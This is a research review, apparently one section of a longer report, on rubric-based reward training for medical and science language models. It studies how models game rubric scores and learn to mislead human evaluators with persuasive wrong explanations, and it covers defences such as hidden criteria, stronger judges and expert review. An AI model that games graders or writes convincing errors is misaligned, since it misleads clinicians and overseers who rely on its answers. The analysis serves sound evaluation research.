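Penalties that catch real errors are hard to write. Gunjal and colleagues found that their model scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench questions whether or not the rubrics contained pitfalls, the criteria that penalize mistakes. They suggest that the model that wrote the pitfalls could not predict which mistakes would matter.

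Grouping criteria has worked better. In the last row of the table above, the model earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage, though the untrained model still scored 54.1. The untrained model may have scored higher partly because it gave cautious answers, which were appropriate but left out most of what the rubrics required.

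Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality declined as the total score rose. They therefore grouped the criteria by aspect and compared answers on each aspect separately, so that the aspects with the most criteria would not dominate.

Another defence is to hide some of the criteria. Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% or 50% of them at each training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. Without hidden criteria, a stronger judge's score for science answers peaked and then fell by 21.5 points, while the training judge's score kept rising. Hiding 30% of the criteria reduced the fall to 18.0 points, and hiding 50% reduced it to 16.4.

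Using a stronger judge during training also helps. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, Mahmoud and colleagues' three reference models consistently rejected between 15% and 21% of newly met criteria in medicine. The loss in overall quality shrank from 2.26 points to 0.95. But strong judges are expensive, and the one Yang and colleagues used for checking cost at least 20 times as much per token as their training judge.

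Length limits are easier to apply but less effective. The research-plan team capped plans at 750 words, and the experts still found them less feasible. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, shortening the answers by 42% did not improve their appropriateness.

New experts are probably the best check, since a model has had no chance to adapt to them. The research-plan team consulted experts only once, at the end, because of the cost. During training, they used a stronger model to detect when the gains had stopped being real, and chose a version of the trained model from before that point.

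### Do explanations help readers catch mistakes?

A gamed explanation does less harm if readers can recognize its flaws. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI, and three groups received GPT-4's advice in different formats.

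| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

*The first two gains were not statistically significant.*

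Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors. The last column gives little support for this conclusion, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Some of the larger gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format, but the benefit was not significant in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

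The list of five diagnoses was clearly worse for catching errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so readers stop considering other possibilities. A model that learns to cover every likely criterion may have a similar effect on its readers.

Citations can also mislead readers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources. They rated whether the sources supported the AI's answer, and they could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

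Physicians were most likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI's wrong answer seemed well supported. They kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings determined the groups. Physicians who were already unsure of their answer may have been more willing both to see support for another one and to switch.

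Results from studies of the general public are also mixed. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people, explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. If training teaches a model to write more consistent explanations for wrong answers, it would remove a useful warning.

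Explanations did help other readers catch more errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. When the model was wrong, participants recovered 47.5% of the time with its explanation and 27.5% with only its answer. Explanations written by experts helped less, at 36.2%. Explanations may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A radiologist has to interpret a scan again to catch a false description of it.

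### Selecting for persuasive errors

If readers can't reliably detect bad reasoning, a score based on how convincing an explanation seems will reward models whose mistakes are hard to notice. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and readers accept 72 of each model's correct answers. They accept 12 of the first model's 20 wrong answers and 4 of the second's. If the score is the share of answers readers accept, the first model gets 84% and the second 76%, although the first misleads readers three times as often.

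*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports this effect in practice. After a model was trained on a reward meant to reflect human approval, its programs became harder to assess, and people's error rate in judging them rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

A grader who checked each claim against the paper would reject the wrong answers from both models in the example, so the first model would gain nothing from being persuasive. But a careless grader could accept a citation that only looks relevant, as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring whether a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that making justifications better at this requires outside information suited to the subject.

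### Labels can be gamed too

A model can raise its label score by memorising test questions or learning shortcuts. Lee and colleagues' small model may have done so when they rewarded it only for correct ClinGen verdicts.

Gaming of classification labels is usually easier to detect and repair than gaming of explanation scores. A benchmark builder can write new questions, and a model that had memorised the old ones will lose its advantage. New questions don't help against a model that has learned to write long lists or claim that it is correct, because those habits work on any question. Detecting them takes a stronger judge or an expert.

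Label scores can fail to reveal damage to a model's explanations. The rubric training that halved Qwen3-4B's appropriateness lowered its score on the multiple-choice MedQA exam only from 65.2% to 62.6%.

Removing explanations doesn't protect readers from wrong answers either, and it takes away something they could check. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing only a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

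### What expert time costs

Checking explanations properly takes many hours. For the research plans, three experts each compared two plans for each of 100 goals and had 45 minutes per comparison, a total of 225 hours. At that rate, comparing two models on LifeSciBench's 750 tasks would take almost 1,700 hours. Biology tasks may be quicker or slower to grade, but few benchmark builders could repeat this for every new model.

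Models can do some of the rubric writing. When Gunjal and colleagues trained models on HealthBench questions, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for rubrics written by physicians. The score was 32.0% when the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, so the method still depended on having good answers to start from.

Experts also approve of most model-written criteria. They judged 84% of the criteria for the research plans to be necessary for a good plan. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), both expert reviewers rated 99.3% of the criteria as clinically relevant. But a list of relevant criteria can still omit something important, and *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that rubrics checked by doctors gave better training results than unchecked drafts.

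If an expert needs ten minutes to write a criterion and one minute to check a draft, writing LifeSciBench's 19,020 criteria would take about 3,170 hours. Checking drafts and rewriting the 16% that failed would take about 820 hours.

Maintenance adds to the work. If ClinGen's panels changed their rules, a curator who spent five minutes on each of CGBench's 2,680 explanations would need about 220 hours to review them all. Labels would need some of the same review, because a new rule can change the correct code as well as the reasons for it.
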